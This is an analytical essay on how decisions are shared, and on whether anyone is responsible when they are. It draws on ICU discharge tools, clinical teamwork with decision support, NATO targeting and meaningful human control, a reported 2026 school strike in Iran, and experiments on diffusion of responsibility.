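Some of this disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the scale. The researchers had not told the doctors that only about 5.3% of patients return or die within the week, which makes a risk of 20% nearly four times the average. Training could correct this misunderstanding, but a unit would still have to decide where to put its threshold. One doctor, who would accept a high risk of readmission but not of death, also objected to combining the two outcomes. The tool would give the same score to a patient with a 9% chance of returning and a 1% chance of dying as to one with the figures reversed, but that doctor would consider them very different cases.

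### A discharge, step by step

*Evaluation of Clinical Implementation of Machine Learning Based Decision Support*, a trial protocol for Pacmed Critical published on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, sets out how a discharge should proceed, though discharges are probably less orderly in practice.

1. After the morning handover, intensivists, trainee doctors, ICU nurses and visiting specialists identify the patients who no longer need treatment that only the ICU can provide, such as mechanical ventilation.
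2. They judge together whether each of these patients is ready to leave, given the care that the receiving ward can offer. Some turn out not to be.
3. The attending intensivist records the team's judgement and the destination ward, estimates the risk of readmission or death from 0 to 100%, and notes the main reasons and how confident the estimate is.
4. In periods when the tool is available, the team then looks at its prediction, and the intensivist answers the same questions again.
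5. The lead intensivist makes the final decision, which may change if the patient gets worse or the unit has to admit someone else.
6. The patient moves if the ward has room. If a patient who was ready is still in the ICU at the end of the day, the intensivist records whether the cause was the patient's condition, a lack of beds or a lack of isolation rooms.

A team may thus agree at nine in the morning that a patient is ready to leave the ICU, and the patient may still be there that night. Doctors may also discharge a patient sooner than they otherwise would because someone else needs the bed. In the survey by van der Meijden and colleagues, 73% of the doctors took the availability of beds into account, and several commented that they would accept a high risk of readmission if the discharge freed a bed for someone such as a liver-transplant patient. The best decision about one patient can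 then depend on another patient, who does not appear in the first patient's record and may not have reached the hospital when the team met.

The lead intensivist formally meets the condition that one identifiable person makes the choice. However, the intensivist can refuse a discharge but can't complete one alone, because the ward must have a bed. When the survey asked an open question about what influenced a discharge, the doctors most often mentioned the level of care and the facilities on the receiving ward, ahead of the patient's general condition. The ward's staff are likely to know better than the intensivist how many nurses will be on duty that night. In Simon's terms, they supply a factual premise for the intensivist's decision.

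Nearly all the doctors (97%) considered the tool relevant for the supervising intensivist, but about half also chose nurses and about half chose the coordinators who allocate beds. Asked when they wanted to see the prediction, they most often picked occasions when staff meet: the late-morning rounds or bedside consultation (44%), the morning handover (38%) and the morning rounds (33%). The doctors had not yet used the tool, and nobody asked the nurses or the bed coordinators. Still, the answers fit Becker and Hoyer's description of a process spread over the day better than they fit the assumption of one decision at one time.

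The trial protocol also departs from the assumption of a single decision maker, since the whole team reviews the prediction. However, it records only the intensivist's estimate of the risk and confidence in that estimate. A nurse might think the patient is much weaker than the estimate implies, but the researchers would see her view only if it changed the intensivist's answer.

*When, where, who, what, and why?* (de Hond, Vosslamber and colleagues, 2025), which shares several researchers with the survey, describes a way of studying discharges before a tool arrives. The researchers used observation to map two sides of the work. The "physical workflow" covers when and where staff make a decision, who takes part and what materials they use, while the "cognitive workflow" covers the factors that influence their decision. They tried the method on the decision to move a patient from the ICU to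 an ordinary ward.

Becker and Hoyer's fieldwork shows that an existing tool rested on a false assumption, whereas de Hond and colleagues studied how to fit a tool to the work before anyone installed it. Their questions about when a decision is made and who makes it can have several answers, so an observer can record three meetings and five professions without having to identify one real decision. They concluded that the method gave them a thorough understanding of the workflow. They did not test whether a tool fitted in this way would help patients more than one designed without observing the work.

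*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) examined AI support for treating sepsis. Two researchers joined six critical care teams on their morning rounds in four hospitals before showing clinicians any AI-based information. The designers later built several interfaces, including one that showed how often clinicians had taken each action in similar cases and another that simply recommended a treatment. They described the recommendation as the closest to conventional decision support.

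### Judgements that colleagues can check

*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) argues that it matters a good deal who sees a prediction besides the doctor with the final say, because clinicians also have to satisfy one another. It draws on ethnographic studies of breast cancer screening and of meetings in which specialists from several fields plan a patient's cancer treatment. In both settings, clinicians worked in ways that showed their colleagues that their actions were appropriate. Procter and colleagues call this organisational accountability. Unlike accountability in Bovens's sense, it goes on all day, usually without anyone demanding an explanation and without any formal consequence.

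Procter and colleagues distinguish several ways people account for their actions. A formal account, such as meeting minutes, is the same for every reader. People adapt a situated account to the listener and the moment. Often no account is needed because colleagues with the same training can see what is going on. Procter and colleagues call such actions naturally accountable.

Suppose two radiologists examine the same mammogram and one of them wants to call the woman back for more tests. If the other looks doubtful, the first can point to a faint shadow, compare it with the previous year's image, and try a different explanation if that one fails. She would explain more to a trainee. An AI tool might instead display a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that contributed most to its prediction. The map can show that the spot that concerned the radiologist also contributed to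 the tool's prediction, but it doesn't change when someone looks puzzled.

Conversational software can now rephrase an explanation on request, so this difference is smaller than it was in 2022. Clinicians would still need to explain their decisions to other people, which is what most concerns Procter and colleagues. They point out that clinicians in healthcare have to use the tool's explanation in giving their own. An explanation that satisfies the clinician may not help her satisfy anyone else. The radiologist who recalls the woman must defend the recall to her colleague in her own name, and "the system flagged it" is a poor defence if neither of them can say why.

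Shared background knowledge also affects the data that such tools learn from. Procter and colleagues cite a study by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel and his colleague Egon Bittner of a psychiatric clinic in California in the 1950s. Most of the patient files lacked seemingly important information, which made them poor statistical records. The clinic's staff could still read them easily because they knew the patients, the people who had written the notes and how the clinic worked. If notes in a modern ICU rely on similar knowledge, a model trained on their text will miss much of what the staff would understand from them.

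Histopathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, depend on laboratory staff to set each biopsy in wax, cut it into thin sections and, in a digital laboratory, scan the slides. Scans of tiny or pale samples are sometimes out of focus, and the histopathologist then has to examine the glass slide. If the image is clear, she may sign the report, order further stains or ask a colleague for an opinion. Scanned images make consultation easier because she can share a case with someone in another building. An AI tool that marks suspicious tissue in the scan also relies on the laboratory staff's work, and it could reduce consultation if histopathologists came to use its output in place of a colleague's opinion.

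### What a tool did to a team

An experiment gives better evidence than observation of whether a tool disturbs the way colleagues work together. *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process* (Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a full-scale simulated operating room. Fourteen teams, each with one anaesthesiologist and one anaesthetic nurse, faced a malignant hyperthermia crisis, a rare and life-threatening reaction to certain anaesthetics. Only half the teams had a prototype support system. The researchers measured the time to a final diagnosis and asked about workload, but they mainly studied video recordings using conversation analysis, the close study of how people talk and act together.

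This method suits the setting because people in an operating room coordinate much of their work without explaining what they are doing. Wolf and colleagues cite a video study by Jon Hindmarsh and Alison Pilnick of anaesthetic teams inserting breathing tubes. Team members adjusted their actions in response to one another's body movements, which is an example of what Procter and colleagues call natural accountability. A screen that draws one person's attention away could interfere with this coordination even if everything on it were correct.

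The support system changed the structure of the teams, how they communicated and how they reached a diagnosis. It also gave the nurses more influence, which goes against the worry that decision support will always strengthen the doctor at everyone else's expense. One plausible reason is that a nurse who sees the possible diagnoses on a screen has grounds for raising one, and doesn't have to rely on experience that the doctor might dispute.

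The teams with the system also made decisions in more similar ways. This could stop a hurried team from skipping a step, but an error in the system could mislead many teams in the same way. Wolf and colleagues also found friction between analytical and intuitive thinking. An experienced anaesthesiologist may recognise a crisis from its pattern within seconds, while a support system that lists findings and alternatives prompts the team to reason step by step. Intuition is fast and often right, but it makes people more likely to settle on one diagnosis too soon.

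The experiment had seven teams in each group and covered only one kind of emergency, so it is better evidence of how a tool can change teamwork than of how large or common the effects are. Because it compared teams with the system to teams without it, it can't show whether the system would have worked better for one doctor alone, or whether a tool designed for a team works better than one designed for an individual.

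Decision software can change a conversation even when no colleague is present. Wolf and colleagues describe a study by Jamie Murdoch and others of general practice nurses who assessed patients by telephone. Nurses with the software had to follow the caller's story and the program at the same time. Murdoch's team compared the program to a living questionnaire that the nurses voiced, so part of what the nurses said in effect came from the software. Only one clinician used the software, and the patient was the person who could be bypassed.

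### Is the single-user design to blame?

These studies make it plausible that a tool designed around one user will fit badly into teamwork, but they do not show that this is the main reason hospital tools disappoint. Becker and Hoyer studied one ICU and had no matching unit with a tool designed for the whole team to compare it with. Their fieldwork can therefore show that the designers' picture was wrong, but not how much difference a better one would have made.

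Most AI models for intensive care never get past the research stage, so they cannot have failed because they clashed with the morning round. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research systematically in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* and found that only 2% of studies concerned a model that had reached clinical integration. Of the studies they assessed for bias, 53% had a high risk of it. Procter and colleagues mention further obstacles, including the cost of building the early rule-based systems and the mistake of assuming that a tool designed for one group of clinicians will suit another.

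Tools for individual users can also work well. Wolf and colleagues cite clinical research in which decision support reduced medication errors and made clinicians more likely to follow guidelines. A warning about a dangerous dose reaches the clinician while she is prescribing the drug, and she can change the order at once, so prescribing comes close to having a single decision maker. A design that suits prescribing may fail for discharge because the two decisions are made differently, even if the predictions are equally accurate.

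Some hospitals have still adopted discharge software. ICT&Health's *Dutch OLVG hospital starts using AI in the ICU* (2023) reported that the hospital had decided to keep its AI discharge software permanently after a long trial that it considered successful. Another hospital in the Santeon group, which includes OLVG, was due to start within weeks. A later ICT&Health article, *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge*, identifies the software introduced at Santeon as Pacmed Critical and describes a phase from 2024 that was meant to extend it to all seven of the group's hospitals. Adoption on this scale suggests that such tools can fit into a ward's work. It is weaker evidence that they help patients, since a hospital may keep software that its staff find convenient even if it doesn't reduce the number of people who return to the ICU.

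The trial of Pacmed Critical should provide more evidence of how the tool affects decisions. The researchers planned to collect data for three to six months without the tool, then for a similar period with it, and then without it again. The last period is useful because a change that disappears when the tool is removed is less likely to have come from new staff or a quiet season. They would record how often the prediction changed the team's decision about whether a patient was ready for discharge. But with about 1,500 patients and an average risk of 5.3%, only around 80 would be likely to return or die within a week, too few to reveal a modest improvement. The researchers intended to use the results to decide whether a larger trial of readmissions and deaths was feasible.

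To test Becker and Hoyer's explanation directly, researchers could have some ICUs show the prediction only to the lead intensivist and others show it to the whole team and the bed coordinator at the morning round. They could then compare readmissions, deaths and days spent waiting for a bed. If the results were the same in both groups, the designers' mistake about who decides would matter less than the ethnography suggests.

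There is also a good reason to address the lead intensivist. Van der Meijden and colleagues note that doctors keep the final responsibility for treatment decisions when they use such tools. A doctor who must answer for a discharge has a strong claim to see any information that bears on it. Showing the prediction to the others need not take that responsibility away, but it would change when the intensivist has to explain herself. If the nurses have seen a predicted risk of 40%, she will probably have to tell them that same morning why she is discharging the patient. If only she has seen the figure, the question may not come up until the patient is back in the ICU.

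## Who decides on a military strike?

In a planned air strike, the pilot who releases the bomb can have far less say over the outcome than an intensivist has over a discharge. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) examines who makes the other choices when NATO forces attack a target. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research. NATO's published doctrine gives the official sequence of steps. To learn how people apply it, Merel Ekelhof talked to more than fifty practitioners, including commanders, intelligence officers and legal advisers. She also took part in targeting courses and observed military exercises.

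*Autonomous weapons*, Ekelhof's post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes an illustrative mission in which an F-16 takes off on a rainy, overcast night to bomb a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates by satellite. She put the mission together largely from interviews, so it shows what practitioners regard as routine rather than what happened on a particular night.

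### Before take-off

Other people have made most of the choices by the time the pilot hears about the mission. The North Atlantic Council, on which every NATO member has a representative, approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns the council's aims into military objectives. Intelligence analysts then look for particular places where an attack would serve those objectives. They study how the parts of an enemy system depend on one another, which can take many months, so they prefer to begin in peacetime.

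Staff then make two checks. In vetting, they ask whether the intelligence is correct and whether the place does what the analysts think it does. In validation, they ask whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Validation depends on vetting, since a lawyer who believes a building is a barracks has no reason to object to attacking it. Ekelhof warns that forces that skip vetting may attack places by mistake and break the laws of war.

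Working groups review each target several times before it reaches a board, where legal, political and military advisers brief the commander. The commander can approve the target, reject it or suspend it until better intelligence arrives. Specialists called weaponeers then recommend the type and number of weapons. Staff estimate the likely harm to civilians, partly with software, and the commander judges whether that harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. After this analysis, the commander gives final approval and assigns the target to a unit. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of this work.

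### What is left for the pilot

The pilot receives a package that describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the recommended weapons, the estimate of civilian harm and the weather forecast. The flight then goes through six stages.

| Stage | What other people have settled | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Planners supplied the coordinates. | Flies towards the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. |
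| Fix | Staff at headquarters identified the compound and approved it as a target. | Relies on their work and on the aircraft's systems, usually without seeing the target. |
| Track | Nobody has to follow the compound, because it can't move. | Keeps flying towards the release area. |
| Target | Intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander checked that the attack was lawful. Specialists estimated the harm to civilians and recommended the bombs. | Enters the coordinates and the angle and speed of impact, either before take-off or in flight. |
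| Engage | The chain of command authorised the strike. | Presses the release switch at about the time that a computer suggests. |
| Assess | Other units may collect further evidence of the damage. | Reports whatever is visible, which may be only that the bomb hit. |

If the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may be allowed to release the bomb without asking for approval again. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses whether the attack is legal.

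Article 36, a campaigning organisation, has argued that pressing a button when a computer indicates, without understanding the situation, is not human control. Ekelhof describes the reply that the pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb will do to it. But she thinks both sides look for control in the wrong place, because it is distributed across many people, and sometimes machines, at different stages of the process. Debates about autonomous weapons tend to assume that one ultimate decision is made when someone pulls the trigger, but she found no such moment in practice.

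Her account shows convincingly that the pilot doesn't make the ultimate decision, but it is less clear that nobody does. The joint force commander approves the target at a time an observer could record, can reject it, and may have to defend the approval afterwards. Of the five conditions in the single-decision-maker assumption, knowledge is the hardest for the commander to meet, because nearly everything the board considers came from the analysts. Even after the approval, the unit still has to plan the attack, and its officers or the pilot can call it off.

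The pilot in the example also has unusually little to do. On a clear day, a pilot might see that the compound was full of children. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the pilot may have a very different role in keeping the attack lawful. Some pilots, however, receive so little information that they don't know what kind of target they are attacking.

### Tracking and tracing

The F-16 example does not show how much control people need, or where they need it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started with a philosophical theory that people control their actions if they act in a way that responds to reasons and that they can recognise as their own. They then adapted it to whole systems of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

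The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Suppose the army moves out of the compound and a clinic moves in. The JDAM will still fly to the same coordinates, so the bomb by itself does not track the reason against attacking. The targeting system as a whole does track it if an analyst notices the change and headquarters takes the compound off the list. Tracking therefore doesn't require a person to be close to the strike. A bomb that could recognise a clinic and turn away might even improve tracking.

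The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold him or her responsible for those effects.

A network of people can meet the tracing condition, but only if one of its members meets both parts. For example, an engineer might know that the targeting software often relies on old records but think that only commanders answer for strikes. The commander expects to answer for them but has never heard about the records. Together they have all the understanding that tracing requires, but they don't meet the condition because neither of them has all of it.

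There is good reason to keep requiring one person to have both kinds of understanding, rather than letting the engineer and the commander meet the condition together. The engineer doesn't know which strikes are planned, and the commander doesn't know why some of them should worry anyone, so neither is likely to stop a bad one. Telling the commander about the old records would solve this problem, but the commander would then meet the original condition alone.

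Tracing is still a weaker requirement than having a single decision maker. The person can be anywhere in the chain, several people can qualify, and none of them needs to have made the final choice. The words "in a position to understand" also make the condition easier to meet, perhaps too easy. A commander with a thousand targets may be able to open the file on any one of them but not have time to open them all, much as Jesse Moore could not have asked about every risky component of the shuttle.

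### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 deaths, including 120 children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 deaths, including 123 children. Early reports gave at least 175.

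The missile was almost certainly American. On 7 March President Donald Trump blamed Iran without giving evidence. The next day, according to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, striking next to the school. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

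The Pentagon had not published the findings of that inquiry by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. The inquiry began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff not to expect a release before the elections on 3 November, though the report had been nearly finished for months. Without the findings, most accounts of how the mistake happened rely on unnamed officials.

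Many of these accounts say the intelligence was outdated. Just Security notes that the school shares a block with buildings used by the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's navy, which were lawful targets. Particle News, a news aggregator, relays a CNN report that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the school as a military site, although it had been a school since at least 2016. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reported that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school. The agency did not directly address the reported flaws in its databases, but said its analysts' work was thorough. If the reports are right, someone had the correct information, but the people who could have removed the target either didn't receive it or weren't persuaded by it.

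AI's role is much less certain. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. That makes it plausible that Maven was used to process the school as a target, but it doesn't show that Maven suggested the school or that a better program would have left it out. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role.

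Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). Both companies have an obvious interest in giving these answers. Amodei's answer is also consistent with almost any account of what went wrong, since a human can make the final decision based on a false record.

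The military's assurance has the same problem. Particle News reported that Cooper insisted humans had approved the strike. Even if they did, it matters whether they approved this building individually or as part of a long list, and whether they saw the note.

Officials disagree about what to blame. O'Connor summarises reports that cite outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, had made the mistake, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Both explanations are partly right if analysts fail to update a record and a program then puts the building on a list that nobody examines closely.

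Another dispute is whether the missile hit its intended target. Some early reports suggested that American forces were trying to hit the nearby base. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council rejected that explanation in September. The mission concluded that the United States had deliberately targeted the building without properly checking what it was. Its members had no access to Iran, but they examined satellite images and interviewed 73 witnesses for their wider report. If they are right, the crew that launched the missile, the equivalent of the pilot, may have done everything correctly. The failure would be one of tracking, because the targeting system did not respond to the fact that the building had been a school for years.

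### Several checks or one

Defenders of distributed control can argue that armed forces do work this way, and that rules written for the person who pulls the trigger would miss the stages where people choose the targets. Distributed control also gives people several chances to catch a mistake. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander would each overlook a wrongly identified school one time in ten. If their checks are independent, all three will overlook it only one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

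The checks may not be independent, however. If the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all read the same database entry, an error in it will probably mislead all three, so the chance of a mistake stays close to one in ten. Each may also take less care because the others are checking too. Ekelhof's pilot has to trust that headquarters checked the compound, and a lawyer at headquarters has to trust the analysts. Critics of distributed control fear that a target can then pass every stage without anyone examining it carefully.

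In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The crew believed they were firing at a different building, which the Taliban had taken. About a minute before firing, they sent the coordinates to their headquarters. The hospital was on the headquarters' no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched, so this second check failed without AI being involved.

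AI can make the problem worse by increasing the number of targets. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff may have prepared many of them well in advance, so we can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on each. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, and that design flaws can have outsized effects because the software does so much of the work. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, said that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thought AI could speed up this kind of error if it only copied what militaries already do.

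Software could also supply the independent check that was missing. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This might have flagged the school in Minab, because it would not have relied on the military's records. It would not flag a school that was also missing from the public map.

### Command responsibility

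The other objection to distributed control is that it may leave no one to punish. The law of war has a doctrine for holding senior officers to account, called command responsibility, under which a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates committed. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors have to show that:

1. the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime;
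2. the commander knew about the crime, or should have known;
3. the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, or to have it investigated and punished.

Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, but the doctrine is older than the court and is also part of customary international law. An American military commission applied an early version of it to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1945.

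Command responsibility makes commanders liable for failing to supervise, whether or not they made the decision themselves. Several commanders in the same chain can be guilty of this failure, so in this respect the doctrine suits distributed control rather well. A commander who approves an unlawful attack can be directly liable for that approval.

The doctrine is harder to apply when nobody below the commander committed a crime. After Kunduz, the American military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, saying they had not known they were attacking a hospital. If an analyst, a lawyer and a gunner each make an honest mistake, their commander may have had no crime to prevent. Some philosophers would call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but no one is. If the public then blames the gunner, he becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish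 calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system he hardly controlled.

Whether the Minab strike was a war crime depends largely on whether recklessness is enough. Hegseth said in March that the United States never targets civilians. The UN mission did not need to show that anyone had wanted to kill children to find reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". Some international judgments have accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

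The passages that Anzalone quotes attribute the recklessness to the United States, but a criminal court would have to attribute it to a person, perhaps someone who saw the note and ignored it, or a commander who knew that the database was out of date and did not order a further check. The Pentagon's investigators are in the best position to know whether such a person exists.

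## Do people behave differently when a decision is shared?

Diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to feel less obliged to prevent a harm when others share the decision. Researchers can rarely detect it in records of real decisions, such as the approval of a military target, because they don't know what the same people would have done alone. Experimenters can test for it by randomly assigning people to decide alone or in groups.

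### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered students in Bonn 10 euros to have a healthy young mouse killed. Those who refused got nothing, and the mouse would live for about two years. All the students first watched a video of gas killing four mice. Then 124 of them each decided alone about one mouse, while another 128 decided in groups of eight, simultaneously and without talking. Each group had eight mice, and all eight were killed if even one member chose to kill. Anyone who chose to kill received the 10 euros, whatever the others did.

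People in groups chose to kill more often than people deciding alone (58.6% compared with 46.0%, p = 0.04). If groups made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Each of the sixteen groups included someone who chose to kill, so all their mice died. The mice were surplus, bred for research but unsuitable for it, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them all. The students learned this only afterwards, so it can't have affected their choices.

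Falk and colleagues explain the difference by how likely people thought they were to be pivotal. Let p be a participant's belief that the other seven will all refuse, in which case the participant's own choice settles whether the mice live. Let c be the moral cost to that person of the mice's deaths, on a scale where 10 euros is worth 1. Choosing to kill then has a value of 1 − c. Refusing brings no money, and the mice die anyway with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is −(1 − p)c. Someone who weighs only the consequences kills if

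1 − c ≥ −(1 − p)c, or more simply, c ≤ 1/p

A person deciding alone is certain to be pivotal, so p is 1 and they kill only if the death bothers them no more than losing 10 euros would. In a group, suppose each of the other seven kills with probability 0.46, the rate among people who decided alone. Then

p = 0.54⁷ ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3%, and 1/p is about 75. If money's value rises in proportion to the amount, a person in the group would now kill unless the deaths bothered them more than losing about 750 euros.

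On these figures, far more than 58.6% should have chosen to kill. One reason more didn't is that most participants greatly overestimated their influence. About half put their chance of being pivotal above 10%, and the higher people thought it was, the less often they killed. Others refused on principle. Of those certain they couldn't save the mice, 17.9% still turned down the money.

The change in people's behaviour had little effect on how many mice died. If people in groups had chosen to kill at the same 46% rate as people deciding alone, a group's mice would still have had only about a 0.7% chance of surviving (0.54⁸). A rule that lets any one of eight people cause the harm will almost always produce it, even if sharing the decision changes no one's behaviour.

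### What people learn from the first round

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. Each person could keep 10 euros or have 15 euros go to the charity. In groups of eight, if anyone kept the money, the charity lost the whole group's donation of 120 euros. When deciding alone, 39.7% of people kept the money, but in groups 58.3% did (p = 0.004), and no group made a donation. The experimenters then announced a second round, after people in groups had learned that someone had destroyed their donation. The share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in groups, but by less than one point among people deciding alone.

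In another version, 240 people in 30 groups chose one after another, and each could see what the earlier ones had done. Overall, 72.1% kept the money, but that includes people who chose after the donation was already lost, when giving up 10 euros would have helped nobody. About 95% of these people kept the money, compared with about 32% of those who could still save the donation. The people who went first behaved much like people deciding alone, and 43.3% of them kept the money. In the second round, this share rose to 76.7%. Most of those who went first and had given up the money in the first round had seen someone later in their group destroy the donation anyway.

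People in these groups may not have felt any less responsible. In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) point out that a person deciding alone who gives up 10 euros certainly saves a mouse, while a person in a group who does the same probably saves none. More people may kill in groups simply because refusing is less likely to save a mouse. To separate the two explanations, experimenters need a setting in which refusing always saves a mouse.

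### When any one person can stop the harm

*Partners in Crime* (Behnk, Hao and Reuben, 2017) reports an experiment with 197 students in Spain. A receiver had to pick one of ten options, knowing only what a sender told them about a single option. One option paid everyone 10 euros. Another paid the receiver 3 euros and a lone sender between 10.50 and 17 euros, and the other eight were bad for everybody. The sender could point the receiver to the equal option or the selfish one. In one version, senders who chose the selfish option truthfully told the receiver it paid 3 euros, and in the other they falsely said 10. Nearly all receivers followed the message. Some receivers had two senders, who couldn't communicate with each other, and the selfish message was sent only if both chose it.

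The researchers varied the senders' pay to find the smallest gain for which each would send the selfish message. On average, it was 1.40 euros lower with two senders than with one (p = 0.003, one-tailed), a large difference given the average of 3.28 euros across both games. Senders with a partner also reported less guilt. Either of them could have blocked the message by refusing, so they couldn't tell themselves that refusing was pointless.

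Senders asked for more only when their partner took part in the choice. To test whether they were being generous to their partners, who also profited, Behnk and colleagues added a game in which the second person shared the profit but had no say. In that game, senders asked for about as much as they did alone. *Shifting normative beliefs* (2022), the later version of the paper, reports that a second sender made selfish messages seem more acceptable even to receivers, who had no misconduct of their own to excuse. The samples were small, with 39 lone senders and 71 in pairs.

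Feess and colleagues recruited 4,680 people online. In groups of three, they voted on whether to take $1.50 meant for a children's charity and split it among themselves. Taking the money required one, two or three yes votes, depending on the group. In one part of the experiment, everyone voted simultaneously. In another, one member said how they would vote for each possible number of yes votes from the other two. This shows how people vote when they know their own vote will decide the outcome. The last column below is calculated from the simultaneous votes.

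| Yes votes needed | Voted yes simultaneously | Voted yes when their vote would settle it | Chance that a group takes the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 49% | 96% |
| Two | 73% | 63% | 82% |
| Three | 79% | 78% | 49% |

When a person's vote would settle the matter, its consequences were the same under every rule. Yet people in that position were much more willing to take the money when two others had already agreed. This was partly because they wanted to go along with the group. When random draws replaced the other members' votes, and people heard only what those members had wanted, the share voting yes still rose, but only from 50% to 67%. The rest of the increase seems to come from sharing the power to decide.

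Requiring everyone's agreement made each person more willing to do harm but still roughly halved the chance that a group did it, compared with letting any one member take the money. The protection was weaker than it would have been if people had voted independently at the individual rate of 49%. All three would then have agreed in only 12% of groups (0.49³), whereas the actual votes imply agreement in 49% of groups. This comparison is rough, because the individual rate comes from people who knew that both their partners had voted no, which may have held some of them back. But it lends some support to the worry that people who check a military target take less care when others check it too.

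### When one willing person is enough

Sometimes one person's action is enough to secure a good outcome, as when one of several witnesses reports misconduct at work. In *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2020) asks whether a report is more likely when there is one witness or a group of them. Each member of a group is less likely to act than a lone witness, but a group has more people who could.

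Suppose that a willing witness wants the misconduct reported twice as much as she wants to avoid reporting it herself. She will hold back only if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that someone else will report it. If there are two witnesses and everyone is willing, each reports half the time in equilibrium, so the misconduct is reported with probability 75%, whereas a single witness would certainly report it. Now suppose that only 30% of people are willing. The other witness then has at most a 30% chance of reporting, so a willing witness always reports. The chance that at least one of the two reports is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, compared with 30% for a single witness picked at random.

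Campos-Mercade tested the model on 378 people in Hamburg, who decided whether to pay 3 euros so that a recipient would get 5. One payer was enough. Overall, people paid 56% of the time when they were the only one who could, 43% with one other and 36% with two others. He also asked people what they would do if they knew how many members of their pool of six had paid when alone. When only one had, recipients were 19 percentage points more likely to get the money from a pair than from a single person, and 29 points more likely to get it from a group of three. When all six had, recipients were 18 points less likely to get the money from a pair than from a single person, and 9 points less likely to get it from a group of three. Groups went from doing better than single people to doing worse when about five of the six had paid alone.

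He found a similar pattern in 80 earlier studies of whether bystanders help someone in need. In 48 of them the victim was more likely to get help from a group, and in 32 from a single bystander. Groups tended to do worse where more than about 80% of lone bystanders helped. He acknowledges that some of that pattern is an artefact, because the rate at which lone bystanders help enters both sides of the comparison. But a fall in each person's willingness to help doesn't necessarily leave the victim worse off. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* similarly reports that people gave money less often when others could also give, but recipients ended up with more.

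### Handing the decision to someone else

A person can also share a decision by passing it on. In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), participants could choose a fair or an unfair division of money themselves, or delegate the choice to another person. The researchers measured whom people held responsible by giving them the option to punish. Delegating shifted the blame for an unfair outcome, and the chance to shift it was a strong motive for delegating. A measure of each person's responsibility predicted the punishments better than measures based on a dislike of inequality or a wish to repay unkindness. Yang and Potters trace the idea to Machiavelli, who advised princes to leave "affairs of reproach to the management of others".

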